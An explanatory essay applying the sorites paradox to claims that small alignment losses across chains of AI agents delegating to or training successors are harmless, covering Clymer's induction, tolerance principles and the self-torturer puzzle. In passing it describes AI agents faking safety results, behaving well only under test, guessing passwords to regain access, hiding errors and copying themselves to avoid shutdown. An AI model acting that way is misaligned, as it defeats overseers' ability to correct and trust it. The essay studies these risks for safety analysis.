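# The sorites problem in arguments that small alignment losses are harmless across delegation chains

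## Delegation chains and the inductive argument for trusting them

A delegation chain is a sequence of agents in which each one builds, trains or instructs the next and passes work to it. In AI safety research the agents are mostly AI systems, and the chain starts with the original principal, the person or group whose wishes it should serve. An agent is aligned with that principal to the extent that it tries to do what the principal wants. Each hand-off may reduce alignment, because the next agent may have learned or understood the principal's wishes slightly less well. The inductive argument for trusting the whole chain is that the first agent is fine and each later agent is barely worse than the one before it, so all of them are fine. This argument has the form of the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet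 taking grains one after another eventually leaves no heap.

### Two kinds of chain

Suppose a company asks an AI system to design and train its successor, and the successor then does the same. When AI systems can do this without human help, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. It also reports that agents now pass hours of work to other agents, while people still choose most of the problems. Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about a system that could develop its successor with full autonomy. When each system trains the next, the successor gets its values from that training, so a flaw in the training becomes a flaw in the next trainer.

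The other kind of chain already exists in ordinary products. A user asks an assistant to arrange travel for a conference with several elderly speakers, at a reasonable price and without tiring anyone. The assistant tells a subagent to book flights within a budget, and the subagent tells another to find the lowest fares. Each restatement is sensible, but the instruction not to tire anyone is lost, and an eighty-year-old ends up with two changes of plane and a night in an airport. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call such delegation recursive when an agent's task is itself to find and assign sub-tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical chain that runs from the user to an orchestrator (the agent that divides up the work), then to a specialist, then to a tool. At every step the delegator may describe the job badly,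 know less than the agent that does it, or fail to see what that agent does. A task that splits repeatedly forms a tree, and a delegation chain is any single path from the top to the bottom.

In the conference example, the agents could all be copies of one model with identical values, and the wording would still cause a loss. In the training example, the wording could be perfect, and the loss would come from what the successor learned. In both cases, the gap between neighbouring agents can stay small while the gap between the latest agent and the original principal grows. The relevant measure is therefore the per-step loss, which is how much less aligned an agent is *with the original principal* than the agent before it. An agent doesn't measure this loss if it compares its successor only with itself.

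### Why nobody inspects every link

The safest policy would be to examine each agent afresh against the principal's wishes, but the volume of work soon rules this out. In February 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote about when developers might hand safety research over to AI. He imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks in a single day. A person might still have to press a button to approve each deployment, but that person would be a rubber stamp and would not know if the agents were fabricating safety results. Anthropic makes a milder version of this point about its own engineers, saying that human review becomes the bottleneck if they cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

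Reading more logs would only partly help. Tomašev and colleagues observe that long reasoning traces and constant context switching overload human checkers, who then miss errors. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a delegator also cannot directly inspect an agent's complete operational state, intermediate reasoning, tool use, or its subagents' activity. Goals and permissions change form as they pass down the chain, so even a full record might not show a reviewer which instruction went wrong.

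Developers also use machines to do the checking. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its codebase, and estimates in retrospect that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful, but it is another agent that someone has to trust. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares this problem to the old corporate governance question of who monitors the monitor, and concludes that at least one node in the chain must verify against an independent source.

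Hence the appeal of an argument that covers all the links at once.

### Induction, briefly

Mathematical induction proves that every member of an endless series has some property without checking each one. It needs a base case, which shows that the first member has the property, and an induction step, which shows that if any member has it, the next does too. Since the first member has the property, the second must have it, then the third, and so on through the series.

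Induction can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose the claim holds for n, which is the induction hypothesis. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim also holds for n + 1. We therefore know, without adding them, that the first million odd numbers add up to a million squared. The equality is exact at every step, so no error accumulates.

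An inductive argument for trusting a delegation chain would have two parts. People would test the first agent as hard as they can, while it is still weak enough for them to understand. Then they would need one general reason to believe that a trustworthy agent produces a trustworthy successor. Together, these would justify trusting even the thousandth agent, which no human could evaluate.

### The argument in print

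Clymer states the inductive argument explicitly. He considers a developer who wants to give an AI system a long task, such as building a safer and more capable successor, but can only test it on much shorter tasks beforehand. In his proposal, the agents start out behaving as safely as human researchers would, which includes trying to stay safe. So they question one another, look for agents that are only pretending to be aligned, and make their tests harder as their tasks become harder.

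Clymer also requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than a human overseer's failures would be with theirs. If all the agents were copies of one model, a single persuasive philosophical argument could sway them all, leaving no outsider to notice. Given both conditions, he claims that the agents maintain their safety as well as humans would at T = 0, and that if they do so at T = N, they also do so at T = N+1.

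The property in that induction is how well the agents keep themselves safe *relative to* the same project with human overseers still in place. Clymer grants that safe behaviour might quickly break down whether or not humans stay involved. The comparison may be the right one for his purpose, since a developer choosing between two options needs to know which is safer, but it cannot by itself show that an agent far down the chain is safe. The benchmark may even get easier to meet as the chain goes on, because human overseers will presumably do worse at checking systems that have become more capable than they are.

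*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*

A September 2025 post replies to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The post proposes that people build AI systems they can trust about as much as they would trust a very good human researcher. These systems would build a slightly more capable successor that is still trustworthy, and the successor would do the same, so no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

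In the discussion under the post, its author traces the argument backwards. Whether people can trust superintelligences that build giant solar collectors around the sun depends on whether the slightly weaker system overseeing them was aligned, which depends on the system before that, and so on back to an AI that humans aligned themselves. One reader objected to the base case, saying that the proposal assumes a solution to alignment at its first step. The small step in this argument is an increase in *capability*, and the author does not claim in the post that a successor may be a little less trustworthy than its maker.

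Other writers go beyond the claim that trust carries over. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects each aligned model to help supervise and align the next, partly because he thinks it is not hard to get the next model into an "alignment attractor state", a condition towards which training tends to pull it, as he writes under the name agarriga in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", which contains AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The post expresses fair confidence that something like this basin is real, but concedes that this is unclear and that the basin may be very hard to reach.

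The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presents a contrary view of repetition, quoting Anthropic's warning that the rare misalignment in present models "could compound as the models build their successors".

### The three-line argument

The argument that small losses are harmless runs as follows, for a chain in which each hand-off costs at most a small amount of alignment:

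(1) The first agent is acceptable.

(2) If an agent is acceptable, then a successor barely less aligned than that agent is acceptable too.

(3) So every agent in the chain is acceptable.

"Acceptable" stands in for whatever alignment predicate a developer prefers, that is, any yes-or-no word for an agent such as "aligned", "benign" or "trustworthy".

None of the writers above asserts (2). In Clymer's induction step, the property is passed on undiminished, though it is a relative one. In the September post, each system builds a successor that people can still trust. Garriga-Alonso and Redwood Research go further and describe forces that would restore or improve alignment along the way. Premise (2) is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to keep the comforting conclusion after admitting that hand-offs lose a little alignment and that nothing reliably restores it.

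The inductive argument still deserves examination because the stronger claims are far from certain. Clymer supports his hope by comparing alignment to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a nudge, but he says he does not know whether the comparison is accurate. If it is not, much of the remaining reassurance comes from the steps being small.

People and machines can also act on (2) without stating it, as when a developer approves a new model because it hardly differs from the last approved one. Tomašev and colleagues describe something similar in chains of subagents. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Present AI systems comply as long as a request triggers no hard violation, so a subtle mismatch of intent can pass from A to B to C without any agent finding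 it large enough to question.

### A running example

Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how misaligned an agent is with the original principal. An agent is clearly acceptable up to 0.15 and clearly unacceptable above 0.40. Scores in between are borderline, meaning "acceptable" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The first agent scores 0, and each hand-off adds 0.02.

| Hand-offs so far | Misalignment score | Status |
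|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | clearly acceptable |
| 7 | 0.14 | clearly acceptable |
| 8 | 0.16 | borderline |
| 20 | 0.40 | borderline |
| 21 | 0.42 | clearly unacceptable |

The chain leaves the clearly acceptable region at step 8 and is clearly unacceptable at step 21. Premise (1) is true by stipulation. Each application of (2) looks harmless because it requires tolerating a loss of only 0.02, but 21 applications imply that an agent scoring 0.42 is acceptable. Halving the loss to 0.01 moves the two crossings to steps 16 and 41 but leaves the argument otherwise unchanged.

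The figures are invented. No one can measure misalignment to two decimal places, the cut-offs could be different, and a real chain might lose a lot of alignment at one hand-off and none at the next, or recover. The example assumes a steady loss because the argument then depends entirely on (2).

This chain also shows that losses can accumulate even when AI agents maintain safety as well as human overseers would. Suppose that humans, had they stayed in charge, would have allowed the same alignment loss of 0.02 at every hand-off. The AI agents then maintain their safety exactly as well as humans would, at T = 0 and at every later T. Both of Clymer's inductive claims are therefore true of this chain, yet its twenty-first successor still scores 0.42.

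## Tolerance principles and the sorites form of the argument

Premise (2) of the three-line argument is a tolerance principle, a claim that a small enough difference never changes whether a predicate applies. People find such principles hard to reject because they don't want to claim that one particular grain turned some sand into a heap, or that a loss of 0.02 turned an acceptable agent into an unacceptable one.

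### The heap in three forms

Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle, and the name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) contains three main formal versions. The conditional version has a separate if-then statement for every step. One grain of wheat is not a heap; if one grain isn't, two aren't; if two aren't, three aren't. After 999,999 of these statements, the conclusion is that a million grains are not a heap. The reasoning works equally well in reverse, from a million grains down to one, and the argument about delegation takes this downward direction. For the running example, in which each hand-off adds 0.02 to the misalignment score, it goes:

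- Agent 0 is acceptable.
- If agent 0 is acceptable, so is agent 1.
- If agent 1 is acceptable, so is agent 2.
- The pattern continues as far as: if agent 20 is acceptable, so is agent 21.
- Therefore agent 21, which scores 0.42, is acceptable.

The argument uses only modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Anyone who accepts the rule and the first line but rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the 21 if-then statements.

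The inductive version replaces them with the single general claim that, for every n, if agent n is acceptable, then so is agent n+1. The three-line argument uses this version. The reader has to agree only once, however long the chain is.

The line-drawing version takes as premises that agent 0 is acceptable and that agent 21, the last in the chain, is not. Some agent must then be the first unacceptable one, because any non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member (a principle equivalent to induction). The agent just before it is acceptable, so a single hand-off, with the same 0.02 loss as every other, separates an acceptable agent from an unacceptable one. That hand-off must be one of the fourteen between agent 7, the last clearly acceptable agent, and agent 21, but nobody can say which. Competent speakers seem obliged to draw a line but unable to do so, and the main theories of vagueness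 differ over how to resolve this conflict.

Philosophers also discuss an informal version called the forced march, in which a speaker has to classify each case in the series in turn. A review board that approves AI models one release at a time is in the same position. Having approved agent 7, the board sees that agent 8 is only 0.02 worse. If it rejects agent 8, it has to explain why 0.02 matters now when it did not matter last time. Calling agent 8 a borderline case doesn't help, because the board must still either approve or reject it.

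### Whether a delegation chain fits the pattern

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions that an argument must meet to count as a sorites. The argument must involve a finite series of cases, ordered along a dimension that determines whether the predicate applies, as height does for "tall". Neighbouring cases must be indistinguishable or only slightly different. The predicate must also be true of the first case and false of the last.

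Whether an agent in a delegation chain is acceptable depends on its misalignment with the original principal, not on its position in the chain. In the running example, ordering the agents by position also orders them by misalignment, because every hand-off makes the score worse. If a chain lost alignment and then regained some, constructing a sorites series would require rearranging its agents by score. That may not always be possible, because a successor could be more honest than its predecessor but worse at accepting correction, and then it is unclear which of them is less aligned.

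Premise (2) already includes the condition on neighbours, since it covers only small losses. Suppose a training run goes badly and the score jumps from 0.04 to 0.50 in one hand-off. A developer who still relies on the argument is wrong about the size of the step, and that factual mistake is unrelated to the sorites problem.

The parties disagree about the condition on the last case. Someone who offers the three-line argument as reassurance believes that the last agent is acceptable, since that is the argument's conclusion. Whether a chain forms a sorites series therefore depends on where it ends. In the running example, the conclusion is true if the chain stops after seven hand-offs, when the last agent scores 0.14, but false if it continues to step 21. The premises and the reasoning are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why the shorter chain is safe. A developer would need other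 evidence, such as a measurement of agent 7 against the principal's wishes, which would make the three-line argument unnecessary.

### The assumption that small steps add up

The sorites also assumes that a finite number of small steps can cross the gap between a good case and a bad one. Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, illustrate this with an example adapted from Rosanna Keefe. A line of men starts with someone 1.2 metres tall, and each man is a millimetre taller than the one in front of him. If a millimetre never makes the difference between short and not short, then the man a thousand steps later, who is 2.2 metres tall, is short.

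Written out, their tolerance principle for two people a and b is:

if |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ φ(c) and a is short, then b is short.

Here φ is a function that assigns each thing a number for its length, and c is the chosen unit, a millimetre. The version for agents replaces φ with the misalignment score m:

if |m(a) − m(b)| ≤ 0.02 and a is acceptable, then b is acceptable.

For this to work, the numbers must respect order, so that a shorter thing gets a smaller number, and addition, so that two rods laid end to end get the sum of their lengths. Hölder's theorem in measurement theory guarantees that such numbers exist if the things measured meet certain conditions. One condition is the Archimedean property: if a is smaller than b, then some finite number of copies of a, put together, is at least as large as b. For example, enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will span a wall of any length.

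Dean and Sanders conclude that Hölder's theorem belongs among the premises of the conditional sorites. They add that, given a noticeable difference and a tiny unit, one needs the Archimedean property to know that finitely many of those units add up to at least that difference.

In the running example, the misalignment score has to rise by more than 0.40 before an agent is clearly unacceptable. This takes 401 hand-offs at 0.001 per hand-off, and 400,001 at one millionth. Smaller steps delay the result, though perhaps by less than people expect. Agents that handed work on once a minute would complete 401 hand-offs in under seven hours.

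Someone could reply that the losses get smaller. If the loss is 0.02 at the first hand-off and halves at each later one, the total never exceeds 0.04. This is consistent with the Archimedean property, which concerns equal steps. Whether real losses shrink this way is an empirical question.

A more radical reply is that alignment does not have the Archimedean property. Suppose a principal ranks agents first by whether they would deceive her, and uses how well they match her preferred writing style only to break ties. No number of lapses in style is then as bad as a willingness to deceive, and a chain that loses only style never reaches an agent that would deceive her. This ranking could be reasonable, but a developer who relies on it must show that the hand-offs lose only style, and showing that each loss is small is not enough.

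Losses of alignment may also not add. Lengths add because people can lay rods end to end, but it is much less clear what the equivalent operation would be for misalignment. Two hand-offs might distort the principal's wishes in opposite directions, so that the distortions partly cancel out. This doubt also affects the argument that small losses are harmless. A developer who says that every hand-off loses at most 0.02 is assuming that 0.02 means the same amount of loss at the start of the chain as at the end, which already requires a scale much like the one for length.

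Each loss has an upper limit, so a real chain might lose less than that or nothing at all. The Archimedean property shows only that small steps alone cannot guarantee that a chain stays good, not that any particular chain will go bad.

### Four premises that sound alike

A developer who says that each new agent is "fine, because the last one was" could mean at least four things:

- **Tolerance premise:** if an agent is acceptable, and its successor is barely less aligned with the original principal, then the successor is acceptable.
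- **Test premise:** if an agent is acceptable, and tests cannot distinguish its successor from it, then the successor is acceptable.
- **Approval premise:** if an agent is acceptable, and it approves its successor, then the successor is acceptable.
- **No-loss premise:** if an agent is acceptable, and its successor is at least as aligned with the original principal, then the successor is acceptable.

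Each premise relies on a different relation between neighbours. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. Transitivity matters because people can usually examine the first agent much more closely than the later ones. If the relation is transitive and holds between each pair of neighbours, they can infer that it also holds between the first agent and the last.

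Suppose that "barely" means by at most 0.02, that the tests miss any difference smaller than 0.05, and that each agent approves any successor up to 0.05 worse than itself.

| Premise | Scores of A, B and C | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 | loss of 0.02: barely worse | loss of 0.02: barely worse | loss of 0.04: more than barely worse |
| Test | 0.00, 0.04, 0.08 | difference of 0.04: missed | difference of 0.04: missed | difference of 0.08: detected |
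| Approval | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.05 worse: approved | 0.05 worse: approved | 0.10 worse: refused |
| No-loss | 0.10, 0.10, 0.07 | at least as aligned | at least as aligned | at least as aligned |

Only the no-loss relation is transitive. If A's score is at least B's and B's is at least C's, then A's is at least C's.

The no-loss premise is also true, even though "acceptable" is vague. Dean and Sanders give the matching rule for height, that anyone shorter than a short person is also short. If every hand-off in a chain is lossless, then m(21) ≤ m(20) ≤ … ≤ m(0), and the last agent is at least as well aligned as the first. The difficulty is getting lossless hand-offs. The running example has none, so the premise is true of that chain but never applies to it. The September 2025 post, in which each system builds a successor that people can still trust, depends on a premise of this kind. Its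 argument is therefore not a sorites, but its author needs evidence that trustworthiness carries over undiminished.

Transitivity would not be enough by itself, because "less aligned than" is also transitive, and each agent in a delegation chain can be less aligned than the one that delegated to it.

The test premise is weaker than it looks, because a test result may put no limit on the size of the loss. An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test could look identical to its predecessor even if it scores 0.90. Suppose instead that all the agents are honest but the tests miss differences below 0.05. A developer who compares each agent with its predecessor then never finds a difference in the running example. One who compares each agent with agent 0 finds a difference at agent 3, which scores 0.06. Agents 2 and 3 look alike when compared directly, but the developer can tell them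 apart because only agent 2 looks like agent 0.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, call this method triangulation and prove that it must work somewhere in any such series. Their proof concerns levels of pain, but it applies equally to agents. Suppose neighbours always look alike and no comparison with a third agent ever separates them. Agent 0 then looks like agent 1. Comparison with agent 0 can't separate agents 1 and 2, so agent 0 must also look like agent 2. By the same reasoning, it looks like every later agent, including the last. This contradicts the assumption that the first and last agents are plainly different.

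More testing can also reveal a hidden difference. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy in which someone experiences each level of pain many times and describes it each time. The person might call one level "slightly painful" on 96.3% of occasions and the next on 96%. A developer could likewise run a test repeatedly on two agents and compare how often they fail. This is possible in principle, but reliably detecting a gap of 0.3 percentage points in this range would take around 65,000 runs of each agent by the usual statistical standards.

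### Acceptable to whom?

The approval premise fails because "acceptable" is ambiguous, not because it is imprecise. It can mean acceptable to the original principal or to the immediate delegator, the agent that made the hand-off. When a developer reports that every agent in a chain was acceptable, this may be true if it means acceptable to each agent's immediate delegator but false if it means acceptable to the principal.

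Exact cut-offs make this easier to see. Suppose the principal accepts any agent scoring up to 0.25 and rejects all others. Each agent, as before, approves any successor up to 0.05 worse than itself, and each hand-off adds 0.02. Agent 12 scores 0.24, so the principal would accept it, but it approves agent 13, which the principal would reject for scoring 0.26. The approvals continue until agent 49 approves agent 50, which scores 1.00, the worst possible.

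Every approval in that chain was correct by the approver's own standard. Every cut-off was sharp and no agent was a borderline case, so a complete theory of vagueness would not have helped. The approval premise fails at the hand-off from agent 12 to agent 13. The chain drifted because each agent judged its successor against its own position, and that position shifted from one agent to the next. In the conference example, the agent that found the cheapest flights likewise did what its delegator had asked.

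Scott Alexander tells a well-known story with this structure in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he does not want people to die. The person then offers him $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. This seems a good bargain, since he would still be a pacifist by any ordinary standard and could give the money to charity. He accepts, and then receives the same offer again.

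On reflection, the original Gandhi might settle for five pills and $5 million, thinking that 95% of his pacifism is the lowest level at which he could be sure of still pursuing his ideals. But the 95% Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself that is 5% more murderous, the 95% Gandhi goes down to 90%, and his successors keep going until one of them is killing people. If each pill removes one percentage point of the original reluctance to kill, none is left after 100 pills and $100 million.

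The story works whether or not "pacifist" is vague. According to Alexander, the danger comes from changes that also affect people's willingness or ability to oppose the next change. A chain of AI agents that train their own successors has this feature whenever a hand-off alters the values by which the next agent will judge. A hand-off that leaves those values unchanged need not have this effect. For example, a subagent that misread its instructions could still recognise the mistake if someone showed it the original request.

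### A judge whose standards stay the same

Gandhi's standards change with every pill, but a judge with fixed standards can have the same problem. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person who wears an electrical device that she can never remove. In Elson's version, from *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, the device has a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting, but she can never turn it down. Each turn earns her $10,000 and increases the current by an amount too small for her to feel, but the high settings are agonising.

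*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes a set-up in which the self-torturer can compare all the settings once a week, so she knows what lies ahead. Still, each time she considers moving up one setting, she would gain $10,000 and feel no difference. If she always accepts, she finishes with $10 million and would gladly return all of it to go back to 0.

The self-torturer's preferences need not be transitive. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) gives a numerical example in which someone prefers setting 51 to setting 4 because of the money, and prefers 103 to 51 for the same reason, but need not prefer 103 to 4. It also quotes Quinn's remark that "most of us are like him in one way or another". For example, one more bite of food gives pleasure without making anybody look fatter, but a great many bites do make a person look fatter.

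The Gandhi case resembles a chain of agents in which each approves the next. The self-torturer is closer to a company whose managers approve every release themselves and whose values never change. Each new model brings more revenue or capability and a slight loss of alignment, and it looks worth releasing compared with the previous one. After enough releases, the managers might prefer the first model to the current one, even after counting all the gains.

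Tenenbaum and Raffman add a variant that fits subagents rather well. An amnesiac self-torturer faces the same series of choices, but at each stage he has forgotten the earlier ones, expects no more, and believes his present pain comes from an accident. He seems perfectly reasonable each time he takes the money, although he ends up in agony. Similarly, a subagent that sees only its own instructions could make a sensible trade without knowing that twenty agents before it had made the same one.

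The problem can arise even when harm does not build up gradually. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing cancer. The damage does not accumulate from one cigarette to the next, and the smoker faces the same choice each time, so smoking never becomes a worse choice than it was before. A delegation chain would pose the same problem if each hand-off had a small chance of producing a seriously misaligned successor, even if most hand-offs lost no alignment.

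### Whether the self-torturer's case is a sorites

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's puzzle comes from having to decide, at every setting, whether a particular increase in pain is worth a particular sum of money. They reject the natural description of her as moving along a sorites series from bearable to unbearable pain. Finding the last bearable pain would not settle the puzzle, because a sensible person would presumably stop well before then.

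Elson replies that comparisons can have sorites series of their own. He begins with an easier case, taken from Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a mere pile, so he can always put off starting, and he never builds it. In Elson's exact version, a cairn needs 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and night falls in ten hours. The shepherd can watch television for two and a half hours before he has to start. If "cairn" is vague, his deadline is blurred, but he still has one. The claim that waiting never does him any harm is a disguised tolerance principle, and it is false.

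Elson treats the self-torturer in the same way. In his exact version, each setting adds money worth 5 units, and the total pain at setting k is roughly 1.333^k units. The tenth turn of the dial adds between 4 and 5 units of pain, so it is worth taking. The eleventh adds nearly 6, so she should stop at setting 10. Real preferences are less exact, so the best stopping point is vague, with a zone of borderline settings. The tolerance principle is then "if setting k is not the best place to stop, neither is setting k+1". Like the principle about cairns, it has a false instance that nobody can identify. Elson advises stopping somewhere in the zone, because any setting outside it is definitely not the best one.

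The two sides differ most clearly over what someone should do when there is only one choice to make. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, whose chronic back pain already matches the pain at one of the later settings. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows they will make no more offers. Surely he may take the money. But if the self-torturer's next turn were simply a bad bargain, the same bargain would be bad for Barry. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a series of choices can place demands on a person that none of the choices would place on her separately. Because the self-torturer has the project of living without much pain, she may stop even when the next turn, considered alone, is preferable.

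If the value of the whole series is the sum of the values of its turns, and all 1,000 turns have positive value, then the self-torturer should be glad to reach setting 1,000. She is not glad, so either at least one turn is a bad bargain, as Elson believes, or the value of the series is not the sum of the values of its turns.

For a company that releases one model after another, Elson's view implies that some release was a mistake and that a sufficiently exact assessment would have found it. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, the company could assess each release in isolation, correctly find it worthwhile, and still be wrong to continue. Elson's account seems to fit AI agents better than it fits pain. He admits that he has not dealt with increases in pain that nobody can feel, because pain is bad only if it feels bad. Misalignment can do damage without anyone noticing it, so a company has a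 reason to count even a loss that no test detects.

### A limit fixed in advance

One remedy for the self-torturer is to choose a stopping point before she begins and keep to it. Alexander recommends a similar remedy for Gandhi, which he calls a Schelling fence. This is an arbitrary point on the slope that matters because someone has credibly promised to defend it. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he did not trust himself, he could have a friend hold the things he valued most, with orders to destroy them should he swallow a sixth.

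*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) considers three approaches, the first of which focuses on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. This determines why the self-torturer should keep to her plan when the next setting looks better. Michael Bratman's answer, as Tenenbaum and Raffman present it, appeals to regret. Suppose she planned to stop at setting 25 and now wants to go further. If she abandons this plan, she has little reason to expect that she will keep to a later one, so she should expect to slide to setting 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this unconvincing because a rational person knows that setting 1,000 is terrible and could stop at setting 26. That setting is also acceptable, and she prefers it to setting 25, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that she pick a stopping point at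 random from a safe region.

Their objection is strong in the self-torturer's case because she remains the same person with the same preferences. It is much weaker in Gandhi's case because his standards have already moved by the sixth pill, and the 95% Gandhi would like to build a new fence at 90%. Bratman's prediction of a slide is then quite reasonable. Agents in a delegation chain have the same problem if hand-offs alter their values, so someone outside the chain would have to enforce the limit, as Gandhi's friend does.

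The limit must also be measured from a fixed starting point. A developer can set a rule in advance that no agent may be more than 0.05 worse than its predecessor, but that rule permits all fifty hand-offs in the chain that ends at 1.00. A rule that no agent may score above 0.15, measured from the original principal, ends the same chain after seven hand-offs. Applying this rule requires comparing late agents with the principal's actual wishes, and long chains make that comparison difficult.

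A developer might try to avoid the comparison by counting hand-offs, as Gandhi counts pills, but Gandhi knows the dose in each pill. If the developer allows seven hand-offs believing that each loses 0.02 of alignment, when each actually loses 0.06, the seventh successor scores 0.42.

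## Why "aligned", "benign" and "trustworthy" are vague

The three-line argument needs a word for alignment that still seems to apply after any small loss. Vague words behave this way because they have borderline cases, which even someone who knows all the relevant facts can't settle. For example, a scale can show whether someone weighs more than 80 kilograms, but not whether he is heavy. The words AI researchers use for agents they would leave to work unsupervised are vague in the same way, even when someone has defined them.

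### Four words and their borderline cases

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that an aligned agent is one that is "doing its best" to do what we want. An assistant that asks before deleting a folder, because it can't tell whether the user still needs it, is clearly aligned in this sense, while one that sabotages the user's project and fakes the test results clearly is not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety and capabilities, describes a harder case. An intermediate version of the model accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic describes such conduct as rare and aimed at finishing the user's task, though the user presumably didn't want it done that way.

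Someone who finds the guessing plainly misaligned can consider milder cases. The model could retype its own password after correcting a mistake, try an old password from the project's settings, or try one the user had typed for a different service. Somewhere in this series the model stops doing its best to do what the user wants, but we couldn't tell where even from a full record of the session.

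In 2017 Christiano described a benign agent as one that optimises in accordance with our preferences. A program that sorts photographs the way their owner likes is benign, and one that moves the owner's savings into an account it controls is not. A writing assistant that praises a draft a little more warmly than it deserves is harder to classify. The user enjoys encouragement, would hate to be lied to, and has no settled view about anything in between, so her preferences don't determine an answer. Christiano wrote that "benign" appears to be "such a slippery concept", though he thinks corrigibility makes it reasonable to treat the word as yes-or-no.

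In Christiano's broad sense, an agent is corrigible if it is disposed to help its principal stay in control and notice and correct the agent's errors. An agent that stops when told to and points out its own mistakes is corrigible, while one that copies itself to another server so that nobody can switch it off is not. Another agent might always stop on command and report its serious mistakes, but keep quiet about trivial ones to save the principal time. This seems considerate if the mistakes are misplaced commas, but as the unreported mistakes get larger, the agent gradually becomes one that hides its errors. Christiano speaks of a "level of corrigibility", which suggests that he also regards it as a matter of degree.

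Clymer calls an agent trustworthy if its behaviour in evaluations represents its behaviour in deployment in every safety-critical respect. This definition clearly includes an agent that behaves identically in both, and excludes one that recognises tests and sabotages only real projects. But suppose an agent asks permission before deleting files in all of 1,000 tests and in 990 of 1,000 real cases. Whether the tests were representative depends on how large a difference "represents" allows, and whether the ten lapses were safety-critical depends on how much the files mattered.

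Unlike the everyday word, Clymer's definition counts an agent as trustworthy if it is openly reckless in tests and equally reckless in deployment, because it is exactly as safe as it appears. He therefore also asks for tests in which the agents appear at least as safe as human researchers. Without that requirement, agents could become steadily less safe along a chain while each one still counted as trustworthy.

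### Ignorance and ambiguity

A hidden motive makes an agent hard to classify, but it doesn't make the agent a borderline case. Two models might give the same answers to every test, one because it wants to help and the other because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Nobody may be able to tell them apart, but the difference is real, and a good enough look inside the models would reveal it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this kind of doubt when it rates unknown severe misalignment as "very unlikely". The writing assistant is a borderline case, because its developer could know everything about its motives and still not know whether to call it benign. Some philosophers hold that vagueness is a special kind of ignorance, but even they don't expect closer inspection of the agent to remove it.

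Ambiguity is easier to deal with than vagueness, since a speaker can say which sense she means. Researchers often use "corrigible" narrowly, for behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. An agent that shuts down obediently but never mentions its mistakes is corrigible in the narrow sense but not in Christiano's. "Aligned" is ambiguous too. Clymer uses "alignment" for how safely a system behaves during its task when it could do serious harm, and says he isn't appealing to its goals or values. An agent that behaves well only because it expects punishment could be aligned in his sense, though it isn't doing its best to do what we want.

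The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this problem when a reader asked him about a future in which AI systems with strange goals lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and political power while humans continue to thrive. Carlsmith replied that he would call this a takeover if AI systems not descended from humans ended up with most of the power. Whether it was a bad takeover would depend partly on how valuable the resulting future was, and if it was bad, he would count the systems as misaligned even though they had acted lawfully. He also saw a case for reserving "misaligned" for systems that seek power uncooperatively, and by that definition these systems are aligned. Choosing a definition settles this case, but "uncooperatively" also has borderline cases, such as lobbying that is legal but somewhat misleading.

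### Agents that are better in different ways

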